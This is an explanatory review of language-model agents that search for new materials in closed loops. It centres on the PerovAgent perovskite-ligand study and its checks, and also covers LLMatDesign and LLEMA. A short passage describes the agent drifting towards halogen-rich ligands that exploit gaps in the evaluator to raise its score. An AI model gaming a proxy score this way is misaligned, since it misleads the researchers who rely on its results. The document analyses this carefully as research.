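# Language-model agents that search for new materials in a closed loop, and how they are supervised

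## What a closed-loop materials agent is

A closed-loop materials agent is a computer program, built around a large language model, that searches for new materials. The model proposes a material, receives a score for it from a calculation or laboratory measurement, and reads that score before proposing again. Research groups have applied these agents to battery electrolytes, cathode films, metal alloys and the organic molecules that coat light-emitting nanocrystals.

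There are far more possible materials than anyone could test, and a careful test can take anywhere from minutes to days, so someone has to choose what to try next. A scientist or a statistical program used to make that choice, but in a closed-loop agent, a language model does much of the choosing.

### The parts of a search

A candidate is whatever the agent proposes for testing. It may be a crystal, specified by its chemical composition and arrangement of atoms; a molecule, which chemists can write as a single line of text; or a recipe, such as the temperature at which to grow a film. The target property is what the researchers want from the material, such as stability or a high conductivity for lithium ions. The evaluator is the program, simulation or instrument that gives a candidate a score, which is only a proxy for the target property. For example, in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials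 Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) wanted well-ordered films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery cathode material, and gave their agent the ratio between two peaks in an X-ray pattern as its score.

A campaign is one complete run of the search under a fixed goal, fixed limits and a budget. The budget usually limits the number of evaluations, because they tend to use the most resources.

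*MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop to compare search methods on equal terms. The target property is stability. A crystal can have a lower energy than the pure elements it contains and still tend to decompose, if some combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has an even lower energy. The lowest energies available across all compositions form a surface called the convex hull, and a crystal's energy above hull is how far its energy lies above that surface.

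After t − 1 evaluations, the agent has a history of structures and energies, (s₁, E₁) up to (sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁). The agent's policy π takes this history and returns the next structure, sₜ. The evaluator O returns its energy, Eₜ = O(sₜ), and the program adds the structure to the set of known materials and recalculates the hull. When the budget runs out (after 50 evaluations in the experiments), the agent's score is the number of its own new proposals that lie on the hull or within a small distance of it (0.1 electronvolts in the main comparison). Because the hull is calculated only from the materials known so far, a proposal that counts as stable in round 10 can lose that status in round 30 if a later structure lowers the hull beneath it.

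In practice one pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

1. A person sets the goal, the limits and the budget: which elements the agent may use, which property it should improve, how many evaluations it may spend.
2. The language model reads the goal and proposes a candidate, often with a written reason, its rationale.
3. Ordinary code checks the proposal. Does the line of text describe a possible molecule? Do two atoms sit too close together? Has the campaign tried this one before? A candidate that fails does not reach the evaluator.
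4. The evaluator scores what is left.
5. The program records the candidate and its score, and in many systems the failures too.
6. The language model reads the longer record and proposes again.
7. The campaign stops when the budget runs out. Some designs also let the model call a halt, as Cha, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *PerovAgent*, do.

The proposal step can contain several smaller steps. Malik and colleagues split it into a planner that picks a composition, a generator that arranges the atoms, a filter that drops bad structures and a selector that ranks the rest. A language model can serve as one of these components, while random choice or a specialised crystal generator fills in for the others, or it can direct the whole sequence. The literature calls both kinds of system agents, so readers can infer little from the word alone about how much the language model decided.

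### What the language model does and what the code does

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot run a simulation, and it carries nothing over from one call to the next. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model becomes an agent only once other software supplies at least a memory and some tools. That software assembles the prompt, sends it to the model, carries out any action requested in the reply, and puts the result into the next prompt. If the model writes a request to calculate the energy of a structure, the software runs the calculation and returns the number as text.

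Engineers call this software the scaffold or the harness. Some use "scaffold" only for what exists before the run starts, such as the instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for what operates during the run. Gertler and colleagues argue that the two do not stay separate in practice, and this report uses "scaffold" for both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus its harness.

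The scaffold also determines which past results the model's prompt includes, and a result that it leaves out cannot affect the next proposal. In the robotic laboratory described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), software groups the accumulated measurements by composition and passes them as text to agents that run on GPT-5.

The scaffold's effect is clearest in programming, where researchers have varied the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile-software tasks (2%) under one scaffold and six (12%) under another. These counts are small and the tasks are not materials work, but the difference is still a good reason to treat any reported score as the result of a model and a scaffold together.

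In most materials systems, the language model chooses the next action, proposes candidates and writes hypotheses, while ordinary code validates the candidates, builds the atomic models, runs the simulations and computes the statistics. The exact division varies. In Fei and colleagues' laboratory, two of the three agents choose only a composition, and a formula sets the furnace temperature at three quarters of the average melting point of the starting powders. The third agent, which looks for anomalous samples and proposes experiments to explain them, can also choose the temperature.

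Takahara and colleagues left more to the agent. Their system, SynAgent, began with no analysis software. After the first experiment, a language model wrote a program to find the two X-ray peaks and compute their ratio, which people had chosen as the objective. The campaign used that program unchanged from then on, so the agent's score was calculated by code it had written itself.

### DFT, interatomic potentials and other surrogates

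Most computational evaluators are ultimately based on density functional theory, or DFT. Electrons hold atoms together, but the exact quantum-mechanical equations for many interacting electrons are too hard to solve for a real material. DFT calculates the energy from the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, instead of from a full description of every electron. One part of the energy has no known exact formula, so practitioners approximate it. They can then use the energy to work out which arrangement of atoms is most stable, and from that many other properties.

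A machine-learned interatomic potential, or MLIP, is trained on many DFT calculations to predict their results. Given the positions of the atoms, it returns an energy V and the force on each atom. The force on atom i is the downhill slope of the energy, Fᵢ = −∂V/∂rᵢ, where rᵢ is the atom's position, and most MLIPs calculate it that way. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes newer MLIPs that predict the forces directly, which does not guarantee that a simulation will conserve energy. A program can use the predicted forces to "relax" a structure, moving the atoms along them until they settle. The review *Recent Advances in Metallic Glasses* (2025) says that an MLIP can at best approach the accuracy of the DFT calculations behind it. Even an MLIP that matched DFT perfectly would therefore reproduce its errors.

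A surrogate model is any fast model that stands in for something slower. An MLIP is a surrogate for DFT. A neural network that predicts a molecule's solubility from its structure, without simulating anything, is also a surrogate.

An MLIP takes seconds. In *PLaID++* (2025), one relaxed 10,000 crystals in about five hours, under two seconds each, while DFT took 12 hours for 1,000, about 43 seconds each. Other groups report much slower DFT. *LLEMA* (2025) gives tens of minutes to hours per structure, and *ChemNavigator* (2026) gives 5 to 30 minutes per molecule. With a faster approximation to DFT, *ChemNavigator* reports roughly 8 seconds for a whole pass from proposal to result. These times depend heavily on the structure and the computer, so the order from fastest to slowest is more reliable than any one ratio. Making the material takes by far the longest. Fei and colleagues' robots spend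 19 minutes dispensing powder for a sample and 20 minutes mixing it, and then the furnace runs for 21 hours on average, with up to six samples inside.

*LLEMA* uses surrogate models inside its loop because DFT would slow every round, and it saves DFT for checking candidates. The agent therefore gets most of its feedback from the surrogates, the evaluators furthest removed from a real sample.

### Three kinds of loop

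In a wholly computational loop, a simulation or surrogate model evaluates the candidate materials, and nobody synthesizes them. A campaign can take less than an hour. *ChemNavigator*, for example, worked through 200 molecules in about 27 minutes.

In other loops, the agent directs people who do the lab work. In *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues (2026) used Discovery, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, to design an organic molecule for the negative side of a flow battery. Flow batteries store energy in dissolved compounds. Discovery ran three rounds without supervision, testing designs against predictive models, and selected a handful. Chemists reviewed these, made one, measured it and gave the results back to the system, which then proposed tests and a new molecule.

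The last kind connects the agent to laboratory instruments. In each of 18 cycles, SynAgent proposed a temperature, an automated laboratory grew and measured a film, analysis code processed the data, and the agent revised its written account of how temperature affects the film. Fei and colleagues' platform synthesised and characterised 352 samples inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox, but people still sealed the X-ray samples by hand, and most physical loops include manual steps like this.

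Agents in the same kind of loop can have different amounts of authority. *A survey of agentic materials science and engineering* (2026) grades systems from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where an agent runs the entire research cycle, which is still hypothetical. At Level 3 people oversee the key decisions, and at Level 4 they step in only at milestones or when something looks wrong. The kind of loop still affects oversight, because a loop that waits for a chemist pauses naturally for human judgement, while a 27-minute computational campaign pauses only if someone builds that in.

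### What came before

Closed loops are older than language models. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. King is not a neutral historian of the field, because he led the later work on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to choose between them. He credits Adam's successor Eve, which screened compounds for drugs, with the basic design of the self-driving laboratory, in which automated equipment runs experiments and the results of one set determine the next.

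Most self-driving laboratories have relied on Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the outcome of each untried experiment and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition rule then picks the next experiment, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones. Malik and colleagues note that researchers mostly developed these methods to tune a few continuous quantities towards one optimum, whereas researchers looking for new compounds must search a huge set of separate possibilities and want to find many good ones.

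The first chemistry agents built on language models appeared in 2023. Coscientist searched documentation, wrote code and ran experiments. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes ChemCrow as GPT-4 working in a cycle of thought, action and observation, with a library of expert-designed chemistry tools and a connection to a robotic synthesis platform at IBM.

Takahara and colleagues argue for using language models because a language model can take in images and text and state its reasons, whereas an optimiser receives one or a few numbers from each experiment and cannot explain its choices. They also concede that language models anchor on early choices and accept plausible hypotheses too readily. Several groups now use both methods. In *Synthesizing like a chemist*, Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick the starting experiments from the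 literature and Bayesian optimisation to guide later rounds. After their 289th sample, Fei and colleagues added an optimiser that suggested 40 compositions at a time, from which the language model chose.

### Four different achievements

A campaign can deliver a high score, a material that actually has the property, a correct explanation of why it has that property, and a material that someone can make. Each needs its own evidence, and Cheng and colleagues' battery molecule shows that a campaign can achieve one without another. The molecule is an organic compound, not a crystal, but few campaigns have followed a candidate as far.

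The score came from a neural network that predicted the voltage at which the molecule takes up electrons, where more negative is better. The network predicted −2.04 volts for the new compound and −1.60 for the known one, while the measured values were −0.895 and −0.762. It ranked the two correctly, but its prediction for the new compound was off by more than a volt, and the predicted improvement was over three times the real one. The measurements also showed that the new compound gave its electrons back poorly in the alkaline solution that the battery would use. A battery molecule has to do this well, but none of the campaign's predictors covered it.

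Discovery offered three possible causes. The chemists ran three tests that it had ranked highest, and the results counted against a slow chemical reaction and fitted a different cause, pairing between the molecule's phosphonate group and potassium ions. Replacing the phosphonate group with a sulfonate group raised one standard measure of reversibility from 0.18 to 0.38 and kept a gain of 90 millivolts. The explanation guided a change that worked, which is reasonable support for it but doesn't prove it. The known compound still scores 0.52 on the same measure, and a second measure, based on recovered charge, went down. SynAgent's campaign also left an explanation unconfirmed. It found its best film at 670 °C, but its account of the bright particles on poorer films is still a guess, because the microscope images could not show what the particles were made of.

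Whether chemists could make the battery molecule was a separate question. Discovery's route-planning software returned a two-step synthesis that started from the wrong ring system. Discovery criticised the route for its side-products but missed this error. Chemists then picked the design they judged easiest to make. The gap between design and synthesis is often wider for crystals, and Sheng and colleagues write that most computationally predicted materials are never made. A low energy above hull means that a crystal, once made, has little tendency to decompose into competing phases, but chemists still have to work out which starting powders and furnace temperature will produce it.

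## One search from first proposal to final check

Cha and colleagues' search is a good one to follow from beginning to end because their agent, PerovAgent, had to write down a reason and a prediction for each molecule before the score came back. A reader can therefore check how often its reasoning held up as well as how good its molecules were. Cha and colleagues did not make any of the molecules, so their study does not show whether the designs can be synthesized.

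### The task

The molecules are ligands for nanocrystals of caesium lead bromide (CsPbBr₃), which has a crystal structure called perovskite. The nanocrystals glow brightly in a narrow range of colours. Bromide ions easily escape from the surface, and each leaves a vacancy that exposes a lead atom beneath it. At these vacancies, the crystal can lose energy that it would otherwise emit as light, and water and oxygen can attack it.

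A ligand is an organic molecule that attaches to the surface, and a ligand that attaches at a vacancy can plug it. Many of the usual ligands fall off, so Cha and colleagues set the agent to find ligands that bind more strongly. The part of a ligand that binds to the surface is called the anchor, and the rest is called the backbone. One common anchor is phosphonate, a phosphorus atom bonded to three oxygen atoms.

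The agent also had to derive design principles, which are general claims that ligands with a particular structural feature bind more strongly than ligands without it.

PerovAgent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, without web access or a database. Its designers left specific anchors and worked examples out of the prompts so the agent would have to find good anchors from the scores. But language models learn a lot of chemistry in training, and leaving examples out of the prompts does not remove that knowledge.

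### One round through the loop

PerovAgent has three agents, the Decider, the Proposer and the Summarizer. All three are the same language model with different instructions. They communicate through a shared record called the Blackboard, which is empty at the start of each campaign.

A round begins with the Decider. Its prompt contains the remaining budget, its last six actions, the results for each anchor so far, and a sample of eleven molecules: the five strongest binders, three from the middle and the three weakest. It then chooses whether to run an experiment, derive a design principle, or stop the campaign. If it chooses an experiment, it also chooses between Explore, which tests anchors and backbones that the campaign has hardly tried, and Exploit, which makes small changes to the best ligands so far. It writes a brief for the Proposer with a rationale and the outcome it expects.

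The Proposer suggests molecules based on the brief. For an Exploit round, it names a parent molecule, makes one change to it, and states whether the new ligand should bind more strongly or more weakly than the parent. Cha and colleagues did not let it predict a number. The Proposer also writes a hypothesis explaining the predicted difference, naming the contact with the surface that the change should affect.

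Ordinary code handles the next steps. An admission gate rejects molecules that are chemically invalid, were already tried in the campaign, contain forbidden elements or reactive groups, or have fewer than 3 or more than 50 heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen). Code also builds the atomic model, calculates the energy and determines whether the result counts.

When the scores are in, the Summarizer compares them with the predictions and writes a short playbook on which kinds of change have helped, which have hurt, and what to try or avoid next. It is told to wait for about three consistent cases before calling a change reliable. The playbook goes onto the Blackboard, and the Decider starts the next round with it.

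When the Proposer invents a new acidic anchor, it must specify which atom becomes negatively charged when the acid loses its proton. If it specifies the wrong atom, the evaluator would score a different chemical form from the one the Proposer intended, and Cha and colleagues warn in the prompt that no check will detect the error.

### From a molecule to a score

The evaluator starts with a 68-atom slab that represents the nanocrystal's surface. Code replaces one of the four bromide ions on the top face with the ligand, placing the anchor above the exposed lead atom. An MLIP called MatterSim then relaxes the structure. Cha and colleagues used MatterSim without further training and added a standard correction for dispersion, the weak attraction between all atoms, which MatterSim's energies did not include.

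The score is the binding energy:

E_bind = E_full − (E_vacancy + E_ligand)

E_full is the energy of the slab with the ligand attached, E_vacancy is that of the slab with the hole left empty, and E_ligand is that of the ligand alone, in the form in which it binds. E_bind is negative when the slab with the ligand attached has a lower energy than the two separate pieces combined, and a more negative value means stronger binding. Methylphosphonic acid, one of the smallest ligands in the study, had an E_bind of −3.89 electronvolts (eV).

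Both ligand terms depend on the shape of a flexible molecule. For the free ligand, code generates 200 shapes, relaxes the 32 that rank best under a fast approximation, and keeps the one with the lowest energy. For the attached ligand, it builds five placements, each with a different starting orientation. The starting orientation can affect where the ligand settles, so the reported score is the average over the five placements.

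A result enters the record only if it passes all of these rules:

- At least three of the five placements give a valid structure and a finite energy.
- The standard deviation between placements is below 1 eV.
- The binding energy is not more negative than −6 eV.
- The ligand still has the same chemical bonds after relaxation, since a change would mean that it had reacted with the surface.
- The anchor has actually reached a lead atom.

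The −6 eV limit is meant to catch implausibly good scores, which a surrogate model can produce for arrangements of atoms unlike its training data. It catches only the most extreme ones. The best ligands in the campaigns averaged about −4.6 eV, so the surrogate could overrate an ordinary ligand by a full electronvolt without coming near the limit.

Cha and colleagues also treated any difference smaller than 0.15 eV as unresolved, both when the agent claims a new best ligand and when code tests a design principle. This is a sensible guard against mistaking noise for a real difference, but the registration rules allow much larger errors. A ligand whose five placements vary by almost 1 eV can still enter the record, and the average of five such values has a standard error of about 0.45 eV (1/√5), three times the threshold. This is the worst case the rules allow, and ligands with more consistent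 values will have much smaller errors.

### Ten campaigns

Cha and colleagues ran ten campaigns, each with a budget of 200 evaluations. A campaign took 4.4 hours on average on one graphics processor. Over 198 iterations in total, the Decider chose 132 experiments (26 Explore and 106 Exploit), formulated a principle 35 times, tested a principle 28 times and stopped the campaign three times. The other seven campaigns used their full budgets. The agents evaluated 1,426 distinct ligands, some in more than one campaign.

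Averaged over the ten campaigns, the best binding energy found so far went from −3.59 eV after the first iteration to −4.64 eV near the end. A running best can never get worse, so the histories of the winning ligands are better evidence that the feedback mattered. Each winner came from an earlier proposal through two to ten successive changes, 6.7 on average, and the median gain over that earlier proposal was 0.78 eV. The average score of all recorded molecules also improved.

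Cha and colleagues ran neither a random search nor a Bayesian optimiser on the same budget, so their results don't show that a language model searches better than a method that needs less compute. A simple program that kept making small changes to the best molecules would also find better ones, but we can't tell from these campaigns how much better.

All ten winners had phosphonate or phosphate anchors, which agrees with what chemists already knew. The review *State of the Art and Prospects for Halide Perovskite Nanocrystals* describes experiments in which Xuan and colleagues coated CsPbBr₃ nanocrystals with an alkylphosphonate as the only organic ligand. The particles re-emitted 68% of the light they absorbed and held up unusually well against water and heat. This agreement is a reason to trust the evaluator, but it is weak evidence of discovery because GPT-5.6 Sol could have learned about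 phosphonates from the same literature.

*Design Principles for Surface-Passivating Ligands of Cesium Lead Halide Perovskite Nanocrystals* (Cha, Brea and colleagues, 2026) measured the light from 4-nanometre CsPbBr₃ nanocrystals treated with 27 commercially available ligands, and calculated each ligand's binding energy with DFT. The brightest samples generally had ligands that bound about as strongly as bromide itself (−2.01 eV). Ligands that bound more weakly gave less light, and so did those that bound more strongly, which were phosphonates and sulfonates. The strong binders pulled electrons away from the surface and created new sites where the crystal lost energy.

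The two studies share a first and a last author but use different surface models, so −2.01 eV cannot serve as a target for PerovAgent. Strong binding may also help a nanocrystal last longer, even if it reduces brightness somewhat. Still, PerovAgent's score keeps improving as binding gets stronger, up to the −6 eV cut-off, while the measurements suggest that a search for brightness should stop favoring stronger binding beyond some point.

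### The drift towards halogens

In preliminary searches, the agent kept moving towards ligands with many halogen atoms (such as fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine). Halogen atoms on the backbone could bend down and touch the positively charged caesium ions on the surface. Each contact lowered the energy a little more, so adding halogens was an easy way to improve the score.

Cha and colleagues responded by banning halogens from the ligand in five of the ten campaigns and allowing them in the other five, with the policy otherwise identical. When halogens were allowed, the agent again favoured heavily halogenated molecules, and ligands with more halogen atoms tended to score better.

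It is unclear whether this was an error. The evaluator simulates a single ligand on a clean surface in a vacuum, and the contacts may well be real under those conditions. On a real nanocrystal, solvent and neighbouring ligands would compete for the same caesium ions, and Cha and colleagues did not systematically study how crowding changes the result. The drift is therefore close to evaluator exploitation, where a candidate scores higher because of something the evaluator leaves out.

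Considering ease of synthesis as well as binding changes which ligands look best. After the campaigns, Cha and colleagues gave every ligand a synthetic accessibility score, a program's rough estimate, based on the ligand's structure, of how hard it is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). They then ruled out any ligand if another was at least as good on both binding and accessibility and better on at least one. Twenty ligands remained, and none contained a halogen.

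The strongest binder in any set is always among the unbeaten ones, so the best ligand of all ten campaigns was also free of halogens. It still made similar extra contacts with caesium, through a nitrogen atom in its ring and two oxygen atoms in a side chain. Banning halogens had removed only some of the atoms that could make these contacts.

The agent never saw the accessibility score during a campaign. If the score had been part of the objective, the agent would have had a reason to avoid molecules that scored poorly, and the designers might not have needed a ban. They knew to impose one only because they had looked at what the early searches produced.

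### Was the agent right about its own changes?

The agent predicted whether each change to a parent molecule would strengthen or weaken binding, with a raw accuracy of 80%. Of the changes that Cha and colleagues could score, 88% weakened binding, so always predicting weaker binding would have been right 88% of the time.

The trivial rule is useless for finding better ligands, because it never identifies one. Balanced accuracy exposes this by working out the success rate separately for the two kinds of outcome and averaging them:

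balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of strengthening changes called correctly + share of weakening changes called correctly)

The trivial rule correctly predicts none of the strengthening changes and all of the weakening ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The agent's balanced accuracy was 0.68, so its predictions were informative.

The two accuracies together can also be used to estimate how often the agent was right when it predicted stronger binding. Out of 100 changes, about 12 would strengthen binding and 88 would weaken it. To reach both 0.80 and 0.68, the agent must have recognised about 6 of the 12 improvements and wrongly predicted an improvement for about 14 of the other 88. Its predictions of stronger binding were therefore right about three times in ten. This is well above the 12% expected from random guessing, but far too low to accept a candidate on the agent's prediction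 alone.

By the same arithmetic, the agent expected about four out of five of its changes to worsen the score, even though the search was meant to improve it. This is partly because the total includes comparison molecules that the agent designed to be weaker. Cha and colleagues had also told the Proposer to prefer molecules that test an idea over ones it expected to score well.

Two predictions illustrate the agent's reasoning, and a chemist could have found either argument plausible beforehand. The agent proposed opening the ring of cyclohexanesulfonic acid, arguing that a looser molecule could settle closer to the surface. Binding strengthened from −3.13 to −3.46 eV, and the relaxed structure had slightly shorter contacts, consistent with the argument. The agent also proposed adding an amino group to methylphosphonic acid to gain another contact with the surface. Binding instead weakened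 from −3.89 to −3.20 eV because the new group disturbed the anchor, and two longer lead–oxygen bonds replaced a short one of 2.43 ångströms.

### How a hunch becomes a principle

A correct prediction about one molecule may not hold for others, so PerovAgent has a separate procedure for general claims, in which the agent must state each claim in a form that code can check. The Decider writes a structural feature, such as a triple bond next to phosphorus, as a search pattern and predicts whether molecules that match it will bind more strongly or more weakly.

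Code first tests the claim against the molecules already in the record. It separates those with the feature from those without, groups near-copies so that variations on one molecule do not count as separate evidence, and compares the two sets with a standard statistical test. The claim becomes a candidate principle if the difference exceeds 0.15 eV in the predicted direction and the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature made no difference) is below 0.10. When there is enough data, the direction must also hold in two random halves of the data.

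This is weak evidence, since the agent got the idea from those same molecules. PerovAgent therefore tests the claim prospectively on new molecules, using matched molecular pairs. The two molecules in a pair should differ only in the feature in question, so that any difference in score comes from that feature.

Pent-1-ynylphosphonic acid and pent-1-enylphosphonic acid each have nine heavy atoms, with a chain of five carbons attached to a phosphonate anchor. They differ in the bond between the two carbons nearest the phosphorus, which is a triple bond in the first (an alkynyl group) and a double bond in the second (an alkenyl group). The evaluator scores both molecules, and code subtracts one binding energy from the other. The anchor and chain length are the same in both molecules, so neither can explain the difference in binding energy.

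One pair could still differ by chance. In the first campaign, the agent designed five pairs that compared alkynyl with alkenyl groups in this way, and the alkynyl ligand bound more strongly in all five, by 0.56 eV on average. If the triple bond made no difference, either ligand in a pair would be equally likely to bind more strongly, and the chance of the alkynyl ligand doing so in all five would be (½)⁵ = 1/32, about 0.03. That is below the limit of 0.10, and the average difference is well above 0.15 eV, so the code marked the principle as supported. The agent arrived at the same principle in the third campaign and tested it against single bonds. The ligand with the triple bond again bound more strongly in all five pairs, by 0.69 eV on average.

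### From 35 principles to four

Across the ten campaigns, the agent formulated 35 principles and tested 28 of them prospectively. Of those, 19 passed. With a threshold of 0.10, nearly three of the 28 could pass by chance even if all were worthless, so 19 is much more than expected by chance.

Cha and colleagues then applied what they call a confound audit. A confounder is something that tends to accompany a feature and could be the real cause of its apparent effect. For example, if most of the ligands with a triple bond also had a phosphonate anchor, a comparison across all the molecules would make the triple bond appear to add strength that really comes from the anchor.

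To check for this, code repeats the comparison on every molecule evaluated so far, both within groups that share the same anchor and separately among smaller and larger molecules. The effect must stay above 0.15 eV in both checks. At least one anchor group must contain molecules with and without the feature, and the feature must appear in 10% to 90% of molecules so that there are enough of each kind to compare.

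Seven of the 19 supported principles passed. Four of the seven were the alkynyl principle, which separate campaigns had each found for themselves, so the seven come down to four distinct claims:

| Feature that strengthened binding | Compared with | Pairs in the test | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple bond next to phosphorus | Double or single bond | 5 in each of two campaigns | 0.56 and 0.69 eV |
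| Aromatic ring attached directly to phosphorus | Ring attached through an oxygen atom | 5 | 0.45 eV |
| Nitrogen in the ring, beside the carbon that holds the phosphonate | The same ring without nitrogen | 6 | 0.26 eV |
| Hydroxyl group on the ring position next to the phosphonate | Hydroxyl group one position further away | 4 | 0.40 eV |

The last three claims each rest on a single campaign, and their pairs have weaknesses. Putting an oxygen atom between the ring and the phosphorus changes the anchor from a phosphonate to a phosphate and adds a heavy atom, so those pairs differ in more than one respect. In the nitrogen test, two of the comparison molecules each appear in two pairs, so the six pairs are not fully independent. The hydroxyl test lost a pair when one molecule failed in the evaluator. With four pairs left, the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. That passes at a threshold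 of 0.10 but not at the more usual 0.05, which would leave three claims.

The language model also designed the molecules used to test its own principles. It had no scores for these molecules, but it could have favoured pairs in which it expected the principle to hold. A stricter procedure would use code to draw the pairs at random from a large list of suitable ones.

### A failed audit leaves the verdict unchanged

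The audit does not change a principle's official status. A principle that passed the matched-pair test stays marked as supported on the Blackboard even if the audit finds that its effect may be due to the anchor. The audit found this for 12 of the 19 supported principles.

The audit cannot overturn verdicts because, if it could, it would discard a good rule about which anchor to choose along with the rules that attribute the anchor's effect to a backbone feature. The agent's most frequent principle, which came up in nine of the ten campaigns, was that phosphonic and phosphoric acid groups bind strongly. This principle agrees with experiments and is useful to the search, but it has to fail the audit because it is about the anchor itself. Every molecule that matches it has one of those anchors, so there is nothing to compare within an anchor group.

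As Cha and colleagues describe it, the audit reports to the Decider, which also receives every principle with its status. The Proposer, which writes the molecules, receives only the candidate and supported principles. Unless the Decider passes on a warning in its brief, the Proposer may treat a confounded principle as established and keep putting the feature into new molecules.

This might do little harm to the score, since molecules with the feature would usually also have the anchor that actually causes the strong binding, but it would do more harm to the explanation. As the record fills with molecules that have both, the campaign collects fewer molecules with only one of the two, which are needed to separate their effects.

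Cha and colleagues measured how common each feature was before and after the agent formulated the principle about it. Features in supported principles became 51.3 percentage points more common on average, while features in refuted ones became 3.4 points less common. They take this as a sign that tested principles feed back into the search. Because the comparison pools all supported principles, it cannot show whether the agent relied less on the 12 that failed the audit.

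Features in weak principles, those with too small or too uncertain an effect, also became more common, by 21.8 points. The Proposer's prompt leaves out principles once they have been marked weak, so some of the rise probably comes from the agent repeatedly modifying its best ligands, whose descendants inherit whatever features they had. Separating the effect of this refinement from the influence of the principles would require campaigns in which the agent cannot see the list of principles. In the meantime, a separate label for principles that failed the audit, visible to the Proposer, would be an easy improvement.

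### The final check

Cha and colleagues checked one of the four claims, the alkynyl one, with DFT. They compared three ligands that have the same five-carbon chain and differ only in whether the bond nearest the phosphorus is single, double or triple. Each ligand had three starting arrangements.

For this check, they replaced the binding energy with the energy of a more realistic reaction, in which the acid loses a proton, replaces a bromide ion on the surface, and releases hydrogen bromide. Across the acidic ligands in the campaigns, the two measures give similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but they order 17% of ligand pairs differently. The DFT result agreed with the agent, as all three calculations for the triple-bond ligand gave a more favourable energy than those for the other two ligands.

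The check supports the order of the three ligands but is weaker evidence about whether the reaction would happen. It follows the approach of Zaccaria, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *The Reactivity of CsPbBr3 Nanocrystals toward Acid/Base Ligands*, who calculated that the exchange requires energy for every organic acid they considered. Their experiments also showed a danger that the binding energy does not capture. A strong sulfonic acid dissolved the nanocrystals completely, and a phosphonic acid removed about 40% of the existing ligands, although the crystals kept most of their brightness.

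The alkynyl effect is better supported than the agent's explanation for it. The agent had argued that the straight triple bond leaves more room around the anchor and lets the anchor sit closer to the surface. In the DFT structures, the triple-bond ligand was 4.0% smaller than the double-bond one, and its contacts with lead were shorter, but only by about 0.01 and 0.03 ångströms. The charge on the anchor also changed, from −0.47 with a single bond to −0.36 with a double bond and −0.23 with a triple bond. Changing the bond alters both the shape and the distribution of electrons, so no matched pair of this kind can separate their effects. Cha and colleagues conclude that both may contribute.

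DFT was also a limited check, because MatterSim was trained on DFT calculations that used the same basic approximation and would share their errors. Cha and colleagues did not run even this check on the other three claims. They did not synthesise any of the 1,426 ligands or test one on a real nanocrystal, and their only evidence on whether a chemist could make them is the accessibility score.

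## How agents generate candidates and use past results

PerovAgent mostly changed its best ligands one piece at a time, guided by a sample of earlier results and a short playbook. In other systems, the model writes whole crystal structures or can only pick from a list, and the records kept of earlier rounds vary widely. These choices affect whether a campaign finds something new, repeats earlier ideas, or returns known compounds.

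### One edit at a time

LLMatDesign is an early, simple example from 2024. A person supplies a starting crystal, a property and a target value. The language model then chooses one of four edits: exchange the positions of two elements, substitute one element for another, remove an element, or add an atom. It also writes a hypothesis about why the edit should help. Code makes the edit, an MLIP relaxes the new structure, and a second surrogate predicts the property. The language model then writes a short reflection on whether the edit worked, and the next prompt includes the edit, the hypothesis and the reflection.

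One run started from CdCu₂GeS₄ and aimed for a band gap of 1.4 eV. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and 1.4 eV suits a solar cell. The model first replaced sulphur with selenium, which moved the gap further from the target. It noted the failure and replaced germanium with silicon, which moved the gap part of the way to the target. It then reached 1.4 eV by replacing copper with zinc.

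The model responded sensibly to the feedback, but the final compound, CdZn₂SiSe₄, looks doubtful. Copper in the starting crystal has a charge of +1, whereas zinc normally has +2. The positive charges now add up to 10 and the negative ones to 8, which usually means a compound is a metal or does not form. The search scored candidates only on their predicted band gap, so it did not directly penalize the charge imbalance.

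The developers tested LLMatDesign on ten starting crystals from the Materials Project, a large open database of calculated crystals, running it 30 times on each. In the band-gap task, GPT-4o with the history needed an average of 10.8 edits to get within 10% of the target, compared with 27.4 for random edits. Without the history, GPT-4o needed 26.6 because it often alternated between the same few edits. Gemini 1.0 Pro was less affected, needing 13.7 edits with the history and 14.8 without.

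When the developers kept the history but removed the reflections, GPT-4o needed 23.4 edits. They concluded that reflection plays a crucial role. However, only the reflections recorded the outcome of each edit, so removing them left a list of edits and hypotheses that didn't show which had worked. A fairer test would keep the measured changes and remove only the commentary.

The second task was to find, within 50 edits, the lowest formation energy, which is a compound's energy relative to its pure elements. The history improved GPT-4o's best result from −2.50 to −2.72 eV per atom but left the average almost unchanged. No version improved on the starting crystals, which were probably already close to their lowest energies.

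### Evolving a population of crystals

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones from the better members, and repeats. *LLEMA*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a language model to make the new candidates. Its prompt has four parts:

- the task and its limits, such as a band gap of at least 2.5 eV and a formation energy of at most −1.0 eV per atom
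- six chemistry rules, drawn at random from a list of 14 (left out of the first round)
- earlier candidates with their predicted properties, including failures
- the required output format

The model proposes two compounds at a time. It writes each crystal as structured data that code can pass directly to a property predictor, giving the formula, the dimensions of the repeating cell, and the position of every atom in that cell. The model has far more freedom than it would with four edits, but it must also write coordinates that make physical sense, and small models struggle with this. On one task, 1.3% of candidates from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 met every limit, compared with 23.8% from the 32-billion version.

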